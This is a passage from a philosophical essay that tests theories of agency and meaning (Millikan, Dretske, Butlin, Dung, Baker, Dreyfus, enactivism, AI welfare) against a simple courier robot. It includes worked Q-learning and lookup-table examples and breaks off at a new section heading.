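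Ruth Millikan's account explains how such a connection could include a standard for mistakes. A device's proper function is, roughly, whatever earlier things of its kind did that explains why the kind still exists. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because doing so helped earlier animals survive. People can also select a device for what it does, as the Panamanian owner selected the two-bitser to detect balboas. Its state then means "quarter-balboa here now" from the first coin it receives.

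Similarly, the courier's engineer kept the camera code because it distinguishes a closed door from an open one. If that is its function, the green curtain causes a real error, even if nobody is watching the robot or interpreting its memory. This history determines what the sentence should track, whatever an observer now thinks. The engineer's intention is part of the history, but on Millikan's account human thoughts also get their content from a history of selection, and thinkers have no privileged knowledge of what their thoughts mean.

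This account helps less with the sentence "Room A is cold." No step of the courier robot's plan depends on that sentence, so nothing it does for the robot would explain why the engineer kept it, and its function comes only from what she meant by it.

Millikan's account makes content depend on history. If a machine physically identical to the courier came together by accident, it would fetch parcels just as well, but its states would have no functions and so no content. Anyone who thinks the two machines must have the same beliefs will have to reject the account.

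Botelho, Nunes and colleagues (2015), in *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own*, try to give a program meanings of its own in a different sense. They focus more on whether a situation matters to the program than on what its symbols refer to. They reply to Searle that bacteria also just follow rules, and that a rule-following system can acquire its own meanings if it comes to interpret itself as pursuing goals. Their agent starts with no notion of its goals or abilities. It observes its own actions to learn what each one requires and changes, which goals its behaviour seems to serve, and how earlier steps contributed to later ones.

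The courier's planner uses an engineer's rules to compute that opening the door allows the robot to go through. Botelho and colleagues' agent works out such connections for itself, but its sensors supply ready-made statements, such as that block A is on block B. The agent can discover that this fact matters to its goals, but this doesn't explain what makes the statement refer to blocks.

### Which arguments also apply to trained systems

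Most of these arguments don't depend on a system having readable sentences or hand-written rules. Searle intended the Chinese room argument to apply to any simulation of the mind by a Turing machine. A clerk with enough time could do all of a neural network's multiplications without understanding its output. *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019) describes Searle's later example of a "Chinese gym", in which many people follow rules but neither they nor the gym as a whole understands Chinese. Searle's claim that computation depends on observers applies to numerical weights as well as to sentences.

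Kripke's argument also applies to trained networks. But nobody specified in advance what such a network should do with every possible input, so the designer's intentions may leave more cases undecided than they do for the courier. In those cases, the designer may have to decide afterwards whether an odd output is an error.

Harnad's argument was about symbolic systems, and he looked to neural networks for part of the solution. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) notes that several authors have since extended the problem to other kinds of representation, and *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) finds it in both formal logic and ordinary text. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) apply it to language models, which turn words into lists of numbers called vectors. These vectors are less arbitrary than the engineer's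 choice of "door closed" over K7, because training gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. But this only relates words to other words, as Harnad's dictionary does.

In "The Vector Grounding Problem", Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière distinguish five things that people have meant by grounding, including connections between words and connections to the senses. They argue that intrinsic meaning depends on referential grounding, a connection between representations and the things they are about. They think some language models have this connection because of the causal history of their training, especially where developers have used people's ratings of answers to adjust the model. They argue that a camera is neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. They don't claim that a model with such grounding understands anything or is an agent.

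If meaning depends on the right kind of history, the courier may have a little of it. Suppose the engineer tried ten versions of the camera code and kept the one that most reliably tracked the door. She would have selected that code for its relation to the world, although the robot itself learned nothing. On Millikan's account, this selection could give "door closed" a content, but the philosopher Fred Dretske would require the robot itself to have learned the connection.

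## The view that an agent must have learned

Dretske tries to show that what a belief is about can help explain what its owner does. A man walks into the kitchen because he wants a drink and believes there is beer in the fridge. But his legs move because nerve impulses make his muscles contract, and if neuroscientists could trace every impulse, the belief would seem to have nothing left to explain. *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (Lockery and Stich, 1989) sets out the solution Dretske proposed in his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*. He argues that the content of an internal state helps explain behaviour only if learning connected the state to the behaviour because of what the state indicated. No such learning has connected the courier robot's internal states to its behaviour.

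### How a state comes to represent something

Dretske starts with indication, which doesn't require a mind. One thing indicates another if the first depends on the second in some regular way. In some trees, a wide fifth ring in the trunk indicates that the tree grew well in its fifth year, and in a dry region it may also indicate heavy rain that year. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, points out that a coincidence isn't enough, since the thermometer in his room carries no information about another room that happens to be equally warm. He also says that a signal carries the information that something is so only if the probability that it is so, given the signal and what the receiver already knows, is exactly 1, so an indicator cannot be wrong.

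Beliefs can be wrong, so a belief must be more than an indicator. In Dretske's terms, a state represents something when its function is to indicate that thing. An engineer puts a metal strip in a thermostat to indicate the temperature, which it does by bending as the temperature changes. If the strip sticks, it misrepresents the temperature because it no longer performs its function.

However, the strip got its function from an engineer's thoughts, and thought is what Dretske wants to explain. The course notes *Robot Intentionality III* reproduce part of an essay in which he says that a recipe for candy cannot list candy as an ingredient. For the same reason, a recipe for thought cannot include anyone's interpretations, which rules out both Dennett's intentional stance and the purposes of the courier's engineer. According to the notes, Dretske accepts Searle's conclusion about the Chinese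 room and asks what a mind needs besides rules for manipulating symbols. He thinks even a compass has original intentionality, and that the hard part is explaining how to get from that to beliefs.

Dretske's solution depends on a distinction between triggering and structuring causes. Suppose a friend's garage door opens on a warm afternoon because the heat bent the strip in a thermostat, which closed a circuit and started a motor. The heat is the triggering cause. The structuring cause is whatever led the friend to wire the thermostat to the garage door rather than the furnace. Perhaps he found that opening the door cools the house, or perhaps he did it as a joke. Dretske thinks that neuroscience describes how a brain state triggers a movement, while a person's reasons explain why that brain state leads to that movement and not another.

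Without a designer, something else has to connect the internal state to behavior, and Dretske's example is a rat learning to press a lever. The rat gets food if it presses the lever while a light is on. From the start, some state of its brain indicates that the light is on, but at first that state doesn't make the rat press the lever. After the rat has happened to press the lever with the light on and received food enough times, the state begins to cause the pressing. This would not have happened if the food had depended on a noise instead of the light. The state now has the function of indicating the light, and Dretske counts it as a belief, or at least a rudimentary one. As Ludwig (1993) explains in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, Dretske identifies the rat's desire for food with its tendency to form such connections when food follows.

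### Three conditions for an action

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, condenses the theory into three conditions. A type of output counts as an action if:

1. internal states of some type are correlated with a feature of the environment;
2. the system learns to produce the output when it is in a state of that type;
3. the system learns this partly because those states are correlated with that feature.

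A system is an agent if it performs actions. Butlin gives the example of a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. The bird pecks at one while exploring, likes the taste, and gradually comes to peck whenever its visual system is in that state. If the state had not correlated with red pellets, pecking would not have been rewarded and the connection between the state and pecking would not have formed.

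| | Correlated state | Learned response | Learned because of the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bird** | Sight of red pellets | Yes | Yes |
| **Thermostat** | Bend of the strip | No, an engineer wired it | No |
| **Scarlet gilia** | Some state that tracks the season | No, it evolved | No |
| **Courier robot** | "Door closed" | No, it follows from typed-in rules | No |

Dretske's standard for an agent is that "The thinking must explain the doing." The scarlet gilia's flowers change colour at the height of summer, and botanists have written that the plant does this "in order to" attract pollinators. Bauer (2007), in *Normativity without Artifice*, quotes Dretske's 1999 objection that the plants would change colour whether or not this attracted any pollinators.

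The courier robot meets the first condition, because Butlin's version requires only a correlation. It would not meet Dretske's 1983 requirement of certainty, since a green trolley in the doorway can cause a false "door closed" reading. The robot fails the second condition because it never learned to open the door when its memory contains "door closed". The planner derived that step from rules the engineer typed in. The robot therefore fails the third condition too, as there was no learning for the correlation to influence.

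The difference matters in practice when a door is jammed. The robot tries to open it, the camera still detects a closed door, and the planner again derives that the next step is to open the door. The robot will keep trying until its battery runs low, and it will do the same on its next errand. Like the plant's change of colour, the robot's attempts don't depend on whether they have ever worked. A bird, by contrast, would probably stop pecking at pellets that had turned bitter.

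Not every kind of learning would be enough. Suppose the robot had Soar's chunking mechanism and stored a new rule after working out which of two doors to choose. This would be learning, so it would meet the second condition. But if the rule came only from deduction, the robot would have stored it even if its camera had been wrong about every door. Any correlation between the camera's reports and the doors would have played no part in storing the rule, so the third condition would still fail. To meet it, the robot would have to keep or drop rules according to how they worked out. For example, it might try both pushing and pulling a closed door, then store a rule to pull because only pulling worked. That rule could be an ordinary readable sentence, so the theory does not exclude symbolic systems as such.

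Butlin admits that there is more to say in defence of requiring learning. Dennett objected that evolution or design might connect a state to a behaviour as well as learning does. Butlin replies that thermostats and plants would then count as agents, but calls this simple reply unsatisfying. He adds that an agent should have some independence from what its designers knew, then grants Dretske the learning requirement so that he can discuss a different weakness in the theory.

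### Whether an artificial system can meet the conditions

Dretske himself argued in the mid-1980s that even the most sophisticated computers lacked something essential to being a rational agent. In *Minds, Machines and Meaning* (1986), he says that symbols count as information only if they have some relevance for the entity that manipulates them. In 1993 he went further and claimed that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible. According to Butlin, his argument was that genuine intelligence must be a product of learning, and nothing can be both artificial and a product of learning.

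Butlin finds this surprising because *Explaining Behavior* mentions learning in connectionist systems, the neural networks of the 1980s. The argument also seems to confuse the origin of a machine with the origin of its skills. An engineer can build a robot that doesn't know how doors work and let it find out by trial and error. The robot would be artificial, but it would have learned its skill with doors, just as the bird learned its skill with pellets.

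*Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993), a reply published alongside Dretske's article, distinguishes between a system that acquires a new representational state and a state, already in the system, that becomes representational. Engineers could then load a machine with states "destined" to acquire particular meanings. Suppose the courier robot leaves the factory with working camera code and a mechanism that strengthens whatever connections lead to a delivery. Its engineer can predict that, within a week, "door closed" will come to control the opening of doors. She would have planned the result almost as completely as if she had typed it in, but the robot would still have to make the connection through its own experience.

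On this proposal, a courier fresh from the factory would have no beliefs about doors and would acquire some during its first week at work. This would seem strange only to someone who thinks the courier's design determines whether it has beliefs. Dretske would likewise have to say that the rat had no belief about the light before training, even though its brain state already indicated the light.

### Reasons and the past

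A more general objection is that people who ask for someone's reasons don't seem to be asking about that person's history. Suppose you became convinced that a woman had come into existence five minutes ago, fully grown. Ludwig thinks you would still explain that she opened the window because she wanted fresh air. On Dretske's theory, this explanation would be false, since she has never learned anything. In a similar case, Butlin accepts that "swampman", an exact replica of an adult human that forms by chance in a swamp, would not immediately be an agent.

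Ludwig also argues that the content comes too late to explain why the state causes the pressing of the lever. A state acquires the function of indicating the light only once it has come to cause the pressing, so that function cannot be why it came to do so. The earlier fact that the state indicated the light explains this instead. A defender of Dretske might reply that mentioning the belief is an indirect way of referring to that earlier fact. Ludwig finds this implausible, because then people could just mention the earlier fact, and the belief would have no causal role.

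His other main objection supports the case for the courier robot. If you believe that somebody has insulted you, you may answer back, plot revenge or do nothing, depending on your other beliefs and desires. Dretske's theory gives a state its content by connecting it to a particular behaviour, but a belief has no standard behaviour of its own. In this respect the robot is a better model of belief than the trained rat. When its hand is empty, "door closed" leads it to open the door. When it is holding the parcel in room B, the same sentence leads it to put the parcel down first. Once it is back in the office with the parcel, the sentence makes no difference. A theory that counts the rat's state as a belief but not the robot's gives a lot of weight to where a state came from and very little to how it combines with others.

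Lockery and Stich find that Dretske's account of learning fits well with what was known about conditioning in the nervous system, but they think it is a poor model of human thought. They recommend keeping his notion of representation for the study of animals. If they are right, the theory explains how simple learners differ from thermostats, but it doesn't establish that everything with beliefs must have acquired them as the rat did.

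### Learning what pays off later

Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions for agency are too weak. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, sorts images into 1,000 categories. During training, it assigns a probability to each category for a given image. The training program then supplies the correct label and adjusts the network's weights to make that label more likely. When the trained network is shown a panda, some pattern of activity inside it produces the label "panda", and the network learned this connection because the pattern correlates with pandas. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, yet hardly anyone would say that it pursues a goal. It has the function of classifying images, but a heart also has a function, pumping blood, without being an agent.

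AlexNet learns by supervised learning, in which the feedback on each input is the correct answer. Its outputs don't affect which image comes next. In reinforcement learning, a system receives a numerical reward after each output, and the output also affects the situation it faces next. The reward doesn't show what the best output would have been. A good move may bring no immediate reward but still be necessary for a large one later.

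One common method of handling this delay, Q-learning, keeps an estimate of how much reward will eventually follow from each action in each situation. After every action, it computes the temporal-difference error:

error = R + γ × Q(next) − Q(now)

R is the reward just received. Q(now) is the old estimate for the action just taken, and Q(next) is the estimate for the best action available in the new situation. The discount factor γ, usually below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The program then adds a fraction of the error to the old estimate.

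In this example, a courier robot learns in this way and has no action descriptions. In front of the closed door, it can either open the door, which earns nothing, or return to its charger, which earns 1 point and ends the errand. With the door open, it can fetch the parcel, which earns 10 points and ends the errand. All estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each update corrects half the error. The table shows the estimates after each errand on which the robot opens the door and fetches the parcel.

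| Errand | Opening the door | Fetching the parcel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 6.19 | 9.38 |

On the first errand, opening the door earns nothing and leads to a situation from which the robot expects nothing. On the second, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the estimate rises to 2.25. Opening the door now looks better than the guaranteed point at the charger, although it has never earned anything directly. The robot has learned to open the door because of what this makes possible. Butlin's term for the property the robot has learned about is "instrumental value".

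Butlin holds that an entity is an agent if and only if it produces some of its outputs selectively through a process that includes learning and is sensitive to instrumental value. To be sensitive in this way, the process must be influenced by information about how outputs affect later inputs, and it must serve to increase some kind of feedback over a whole episode. AlexNet does not qualify because its training takes no account of such effects. Programs that only learn which of several slot machines pays best don't qualify either, since pulling a lever doesn't change the situation they face. Nor does a language model that has only learned to predict the next word, but Butlin allows that language-based systems could be agents if they choose what to write for its effect on the rest of a conversation.

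The original courier fails for the opposite reason. It opens the door for the sake of the parcel, but it has not learned to. Butlin describes a robot programmed to move efficiently through one particular maze, whose behaviour is instrumental but not learned, and he says explicitly that a planner working from a programmer's model is not an agent. By contrast, a program called R-Max is an agent. It explores its surroundings and records in tables where each action leads and how much reward to expect. It then looks ahead a fixed number of steps and chooses the most rewarding sequence of actions. It needs no neural network, and apart from the rewards, its lookahead is much like the courier's.

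It follows that two robots could have the same tables and search procedure, and take the same steps to the same parcel, while only one was an agent. Butlin accepts this. He thinks a network that has stopped learning remains an agent, because its outputs still result from what it learned. In his view, a network trained to copy that agent's behaviour from examples is not an agent, because its learning was never sensitive to consequences.

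Butlin considers basing agency on the reasoning that takes place just before an output, which would favour the planner. He objects that this cannot separate AlexNet from DQN, a network that learned to play Atari games by reinforcement learning, because neither reasons much before responding. The objection shows that reasoning in the moment is not the only route to agency, but it could still be one of them. Butlin concludes that an agent's dispositions must come from "learning or reasoning" that is sensitive to instrumental value. Read on its own, that phrase would include the courier, whose planner derives the need to open the door from the goal and the rules.

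Butlin cares about history because it supplies a standard of success, as it does in Millikan's account of functions. A learner's past rewards explain what its behaviour is for. He calls such a standard a "goal" when it applies to a whole system, and he notes that people can also have a goal in a second sense, when they have something in mind. The courier's stored sentence "parcel in A" might be a goal in some sense like the second, but it did not come from learning.

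### Planning that does not count as planning

Learning need not be a requirement for agency as a whole. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung rates systems on five dimensions, and learning affects only some of them. The courier robot rates higher on some of these dimensions than on others.

| Dimension | What Dung looks for | The courier robot |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Aiming for certain states in many situations, despite disturbances | Present, within two rooms |
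| Autonomy | Acting without prompting; at a high level, relying more on learning than on built-in knowledge | Low, since it waits for an errand and never learns |
| Efficacy | Changing the world without human help | High for its one task |
| Planning | Making decisions that depend on one another over time, with a learned sensitivity to instrumental value | None |
| Intentionality | Having beliefs and being able to reflect on them as reasons | Perhaps beliefs, but no reflection |

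Dung follows Dennett on the minimal level of goal-directedness. A chess engine qualifies because ascribing goals to it, such as capturing the queen, helps people understand what it does. A pocket calculator doesn't, because there is no state it keeps seeking. The higher level requires a system to represent the value of outcomes separately from what its actions lead to, and to choose by combining the two. The courier comes fairly close, since it stores its goal apart from its action descriptions and the planner uses both. But it only distinguishes reaching the goal from not reaching it, and it doesn't calculate expected values.

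Oddly, the robot scores nothing for planning even though it is built around a planner. Dung takes the requirement of learned sensitivity from Butlin and argues that planning contributes to agency only if it involves some flexibility, and that the relevant flexibility requires the ability to learn which actions lead to which results. This is close to a definition, and Dung gives no separate reason to discount the other sort of flexibility the courier showed when it put the parcel down to open the door. Chai and Railton avoid the difficulty by treating planning and learning as separate dimensions. On Dung's scale, the same courier would have at least a minimal capacity for planning if it had worked out its four action descriptions by experimenting with doors and parcels instead of receiving them from the engineer.

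## The view that an agent needs a perspective and interests of its own

On the last of the five views, a courier robot that had worked out its own action descriptions by experiment would still not be an agent, because it would have no point of view and nothing to gain or lose from the errand. People who hold this view think that neither better reasoning nor learning would provide what is missing. Some say the robot lacks the ability to think of itself as "I", while others say it lacks a body with needs and skills, or an existence that depends on what it does.

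### Baker on thinking of oneself as "I"

The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker (1981), in *Why Computers Can't Act*, gives a short argument:

1. An agent must be able to form intentions.
2. Forming intentions requires an irreducible first-person perspective.
3. Machines lack such a perspective.
4. So machines are not agents.

She treats the link between agency and intentions as a matter of definition. She also grants, for the sake of argument, that computers have thoughts, in the weak sense of internal states with content. Her argument therefore doesn't depend on whether a machine's symbols mean anything.

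Having a first-person perspective means being able to think of oneself as oneself, not just as whoever fits some name or description. In Baker's story, kidnappers hit a New York millionaire called J. Johnson on the head and leave him in Vermont with no memory of his life. While working on a sheep farm, he reads in the newspaper about the missing J. Johnson. He believes that J. Johnson is wealthy, but not that he himself is. Then he wins the lottery and reads that J. Johnson's business empire has collapsed. Now he believes that he himself is wealthy and that J. Johnson is not. Since he can hold either belief without the other, they are different beliefs, even though both are about him.

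Baker follows the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda in holding that to intend something is to endorse a thought of the form "I shall do A". The thought must be in the first person. If the amnesiac read that J. Johnson had to appear in court on Monday, he might agree that J. Johnson should go, but he would not intend to go himself. Intentions also depend on first-person beliefs. When Woodrow Wilson intended to make the world safe for democracy, he must have believed that he himself could influence other nations and that the outcome was not settled whatever he did. Some intentions seem to be about other people, as when Jake intends for Dan to go home. Baker replies that Jake then intends to do something himself, such as telling Dan to leave.

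Baker thinks that for a computer, "I" is just another name. Printing the word doesn't show that a program has a first-person perspective, any more than the label "Don't drink me" shows that a bottle of poison has one. A person who says "I have heartburn" may actually be having a mild heart attack, but she can't have mistaken someone else for herself. A computer called Q could make that kind of mistake, since it might answer correctly when a question about itself or another computer, R, calls for a name, but answer as if it were R when the question calls for "I".

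Baker also argues that nobody could program a first-person perspective, because no rule leads from facts about a person to thoughts about "me". Oedipus knew that Laius had died at a crossroads and that he had killed a man at a crossroads, but did not conclude that he was Laius's killer. She thinks people can infer new first-person beliefs only if they already have some.

### Giving the robot a symbol for itself

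The original courier fails Baker's test. Its memory contains sentences such as "robot in A", where "robot" is a name, and the steps of its plan have no subject. They don't need one, because only one robot can carry them out.

But a symbolic system can also have a symbol for itself that works differently from its names for things. Pollock and the computer scientist William Rapaport, who worked on a program called Cassie, both favoured giving a system such a symbol. Suppose the courier is one of several robots and its number is 7. The engineer adds the symbol "me" and connects it to the hardware, so that reports from the robot's own camera enter its memory as facts about "me" and its wheels turn only for steps whose subject is "me".

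A message now arrives that unit 7 is blocking the fire exit. If the robot's memory doesn't contain the sentence "I am unit 7", the planner concludes that unit 7 should move, but the robot stays still. If the engineer adds that sentence, the robot drives away. To explain the difference, an observer has to say that the robot at first believed that unit 7 was blocking the exit, but not that it itself was. Baker claims that nobody ever needs this kind of description for a computer.

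Her other arguments also look weaker against this robot. The camera supplies its first belief about "me", so it doesn't have to infer that belief from facts about unit 7, and Baker doesn't think that people infer their first one either. Q's mistake is about an English word, and small children sometimes confuse "I" and "you" too while still knowing who is hungry.

Baker could answer that the symbol does what first-person thoughts do but leaves out the perspective. She thinks no list of observable conditions could show that something has a first-person perspective, just as none could show that another being has a mind. However, her case against machines rested on differences in how they use "I". If the engineer can remove those differences, the only doubt left is whether the robot is conscious, and Baker's argument was supposed to work without settling that question.

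Her standard is also very demanding. She accepts that dogs do things intentionally in a looser sense, but denies that dogs, or even chimpanzees trained to recognise themselves, can have the thoughts that full agency requires. The courier could therefore fail her test and still be an agent in whatever sense a dog is one.

### Dreyfus on bodies and needs

In *What Computers Can't Do*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argues that being concerned about something is already a way of seeing the situation, and that people don't discover what matters by comparing a store of facts with a goal. He borrows an example from Charles Taylor, in which a man who bets on horses reads in the obituaries that a jockey's mother has died, and for once bets against what the horses' past results suggest. He has no rule connecting funerals with racing. But he wants to pick a winner and knows what it is to strain to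 win, so anything that might weaken a jockey's will strikes him as a danger. A program would need rules for picking out the relevant facts, and Dreyfus thinks it would then need more rules for applying those rules.

Dreyfus traces this ability to the body. A learner driver follows rules slowly and awkwardly until her body takes over, and he doubts that she then keeps following the same rules unconsciously. Someone who reaches for water and drinks milk by mistake tastes neither at first, because her expectations shape what she tastes. If a person waving her hand about happens to touch something that satisfies a need, she can do the same again without calculating where her hand is. The programmers of early robot arms had to calculate every path through space and ran into trouble because two points can be close together but require very different movements, as when a person scratches her ear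 and then her back.

Dreyfus also distinguishes human needs from a machine's objectives, which have to be specific and which the program checks at set points. A need may have no definite object until something satisfies it. For example, a man who falls in love did not need that particular woman before he met her, but afterwards he does, and many other things in his life take on a new importance.

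The courier's goal, "parcel in A", is specific from the start, and checking it after each step doesn't make any fact stand out as welcome or alarming. The courier stores "room A is cold" just as it stores "door open", whereas a person fetching the parcel would feel the draught and might push the door shut. The engineer could add "room A is warm" as another goal, but Dreyfus would say that she had only lengthened the table of objectives. The same objection applies to the courier that learned by reward, because somebody else wrote the table that gave it 10 points for a parcel.

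Dreyfus sees no reason in principle why people could not build an artificial agent from parts sufficiently like those of a human body. He doubts only that a digital computer following rules could be an agent, even if it had wheels and an arm.

### Papert's reply

The AI researcher Seymour Papert attacked Dreyfus's position before the book appeared. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) answers two earlier papers, one of which questioned whether a computer could move a mechanical arm fast enough to play ping-pong. He replies that this is a routine engineering problem on which existential philosophers have nothing to offer.

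He objects more generally that Dreyfus relies on introspection. How thinking feels to people does not show how a machine must work to get the same result, and it shows little about how brains work. A person looking at a clear blue sky sees no sign of the separate receptors in her retina. Similarly, a skilled driver's brain may be following rules she is unaware of.

Papert also accuses Dreyfus of concluding that a problem is unsolvable whenever one method fails. For example, Dreyfus writes as if a computer could find an item in a long list only by checking the entries one at a time. Dreyfus also draws conclusions about all digital computers from the small machines of the first decade, without considering what a machine with a million times their capacity could do. Papert adds that a program beat Dreyfus at chess while one of his papers was in press.

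Papert has turned out to be right about performance. Dreyfus used speech recognition as a leading example of a task that needs bodily anticipation, at a time when machines could tell apart only 20 to 100 sound patterns. Digital computers now transcribe ordinary speech, but they use trained neural networks rather than lists of features that programmers wrote. Dreyfus therefore had good reason to doubt the methods of his day.

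None of this shows that anything matters to a machine. If a courier detected every draught and shut every door, the temperature might still not matter to it. Papert separates what machines can do from whether their inner experience would resemble ours, and declines to discuss their experience.

### The enactive definition

Enactivism, an approach in cognitive science, explains minds by starting from the way organisms keep themselves going. It offers a more exact account of what having a stake involves. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, think it too easy to call anything with sensors and effectors an agent. They set three conditions:

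- individuality: the system marks itself off from its surroundings, so that no observer has to decide which parts belong to it;
- interactional asymmetry: the system is an active source of what happens between it and its surroundings;
- normativity: the system acts according to norms that arise from its own organisation, so it can fail by its own standard.

The asymmetry is hard to define. It can't just be a matter of who supplies the energy, because a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. Statistics about causes don't settle it either. For most of the way down, a person diving off a cliff and a person falling off it are in nearly the same physical situation. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore look at who changes the conditions of the interaction:

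dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

S is the state of the system and E the state of its environment. In the first two equations, each changes in a way that depends on both. Q stands for all the conditions on the interaction, and p for those that the system can alter. In the last equation, the system's own state changes p during a period T. The diver changes the conditions when she uses her muscles to go from standing on rock to falling through air, even though gravity causes nearly everything that happens after that.

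The first four rows of this table are Barandiaran and colleagues' own examples. The last applies their conditions to the courier.

| System | Individual? | Active source? | Norm of its own? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
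| Courier fetching a parcel | No | Partly | No | No |

A bacterium consists of chemical processes that would each run down without the others. Together they keep rebuilding the cell and its membrane. If the bacterium doesn't find food, these processes stop and it no longer exists. That gives it a standard by which swimming towards food is the right thing to do, whatever anyone watching thinks.

The courier robot's parts don't keep one another in existence. Its gripper is still a gripper after the robot has been switched off for a year. If the parcel never arrives, the engineer may be annoyed, but the robot is no worse off. The robot does change the conditions of its interaction when it opens the door, but Barandiaran and colleagues require such control to come from the system as a whole. They say that a subsystem regulating the rest of the system by a fixed norm acts like an outside constraint,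 and the planner with its typed-in goal seems to be such a subsystem.

The robot comes closest to meeting the definition when its battery falls to a fifth and it heads for the charger. It needs charge to drive and must drive to recharge, so each process would run down without the other. The loop is very small and the engineer chose the threshold, but on this view a fixed reaction with no lookahead still brings the robot nearer to agency than its most sophisticated plan does. Learning matters as little as planning. A bacterium can be an agent without having learned to swim towards food, and learning to play Atari games doesn't make a network an agent, because the network has nothing at stake in the score.

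An employee who fetches a parcel for her boss also gets her goal from somebody else. Barandiaran and colleagues can reply that she makes the goal her own, and that success or failure then affects her. They also allow norms that don't directly serve biological survival, because habits, patterns of brain activity and social life can sustain themselves too. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) traces agency from self-maintaining protocells up to human autonomy.

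This wider notion of self-maintenance helps account for people who act against their own survival, such as hunger strikers. It also allows for artificial agents, since an agent need not be alive. But it makes the definition harder to apply, because it is much less clear when a habit or a social identity has stopped maintaining itself than when a cell has.

### Whether agency could give a machine moral status

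If something has interests, people may have reason to take them into account. A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. According to Dung, the dominant view bases moral status on sentience, the capacity for pleasant and unpleasant experiences. Some philosophers think certain forms of agency would be enough for moral status, even without sentience.

In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argue that there is a realistic chance both that "robust agency" is sufficient for moral status and that some AI systems will soon have it. They distinguish three grades of agency, each including the one above it in the table.

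| Grade | What it takes | Why it might matter morally |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional agency | Setting and pursuing goals through beliefs, desires and intentions | A life may go better when its owner's desires come true |
| Reflective agency | Accepting or rejecting one's own beliefs, desires and intentions | Desires become one's own in a new sense, and one can care how one relates to others |
| Rational agency | Judging whether these attitudes are justified, and adopting principles | One can make agreements with others and, on Kantian views, is owed respect |

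The case for intentional agency depends on the idea that frustrating a desire can harm someone who doesn't feel it. Some philosophers think events after a person's death can harm her in this way. But she was conscious when she formed the desire, so the example doesn't show that a being that was never conscious could be harmed this way. Long and colleagues call the view that agency is enough without consciousness "far from secure". They find it much more plausible that consciousness and agency together are enough.

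Long and colleagues' description of intentional agency fits the courier surprisingly well. It requires mental states that represent what is the case, what ought to be the case and what to do, and that work together to turn perception into behaviour. The courier has a list of facts, a goal and a plan, and these connect its camera to its gripper. Long and colleagues associate learning with intentional agency but don't require it, so the courier's fixed rules would not exclude it. They could exclude the courier because it doesn't set its own goals, or because its states aren't mental. They note that, on some views, only conscious beings have beliefs or desires.

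If neither reason holds, a lost parcel makes the courier's life go worse, and something similar was already true of Shakey. Few people would accept that. Long and colleagues set aside thermostats and very simple learning programs because their argument relies on a more demanding kind of agency. The courier example suggests that intentional agency, as they describe it, may not be demanding enough to support their moral argument.

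Dung does not commit himself to the view that agency can ground moral status. He thinks that a system must at least be goal-directed to have interests based on agency, but that this isn't enough, because those interests may not matter to the system. Bacteria are goal-directed in his minimal sense, and hardly anyone thinks it wrong to kill them by boiling water. Long-term planning would add interests in the more distant future, which might be relevant to whether it is wrong to destroy the system, but it would not make those interests matter if the others did not.

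A better candidate, which Dung takes from the philosopher Jonathan Birch, is the ability to reflect on one's interests and endorse them. A being that does this cares about its interests. The courier robot cannot do this, so on this proposal nobody wrongs it by cancelling its errand.

An engineer could try to add the missing ability with more fixed rules. Before each errand, the program would check the goal against a list of principles. It would store "I endorse this goal" if the goal complied and delete the goal if it didn't. The courier would then refuse to leave a parcel in front of the fire exit, and its memory would contain sentences about its own goals. But it would store "I endorse this goal" for any goal that passed the check, and it would lose no more than before if the errand were cancelled.

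## Whether it matters if a competence was learned, computed or written in

One way to test the view that an agent must have learned is to keep a robot's behaviour the same and vary only where that behaviour came from. Suppose the engineer builds three courier robots that must each take the parcel to room A. The door may shut at any moment, so each robot must handle 12 situations: two positions for the robot (room A or room B), two states of the door, and three positions for the parcel (room A, room B or the robot's hand).

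The table robot follows a list that she wrote by hand, with one action for each situation.

| Parcel | Robot in A, door closed | Robot in A, door open | Robot in B, door closed | Robot in B, door open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **In A** | Stop | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| **In B** | Open door | Go to B | Open door | Pick up |
| **In hand** | Put down | Put down | Put down | Go to A |

The planner robot is the original courier, which works out what to do from its four action descriptions. The trained robot started with no list or descriptions. It tried actions at random, earned points whenever the parcel reached room A, and adjusted its estimates by Q-learning until it always took the quickest route. The engineer then switched the learning off. If she prints the action it rates highest in each situation, she gets the same 12 entries she wrote for the table robot.

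With ten parcels, the table grows to 24,576 entries. If the robot's hand is empty, each parcel is in one of two rooms, which gives 1,024 arrangements. If it is carrying one of the ten, the other nine can be arranged in 512 ways, which gives another 5,120. Each of these 6,144 arrangements can occur with any of the four combinations of robot position and door state. To handle the extra parcels, the planner needs only their names and positions. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) argues more generally that a lookup table will not work for realistic agents in complex environments. That is a good reason to expect few real agents to be tables, but it doesn't show that a table small enough to build couldn't be an agent.

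### Changing the goal

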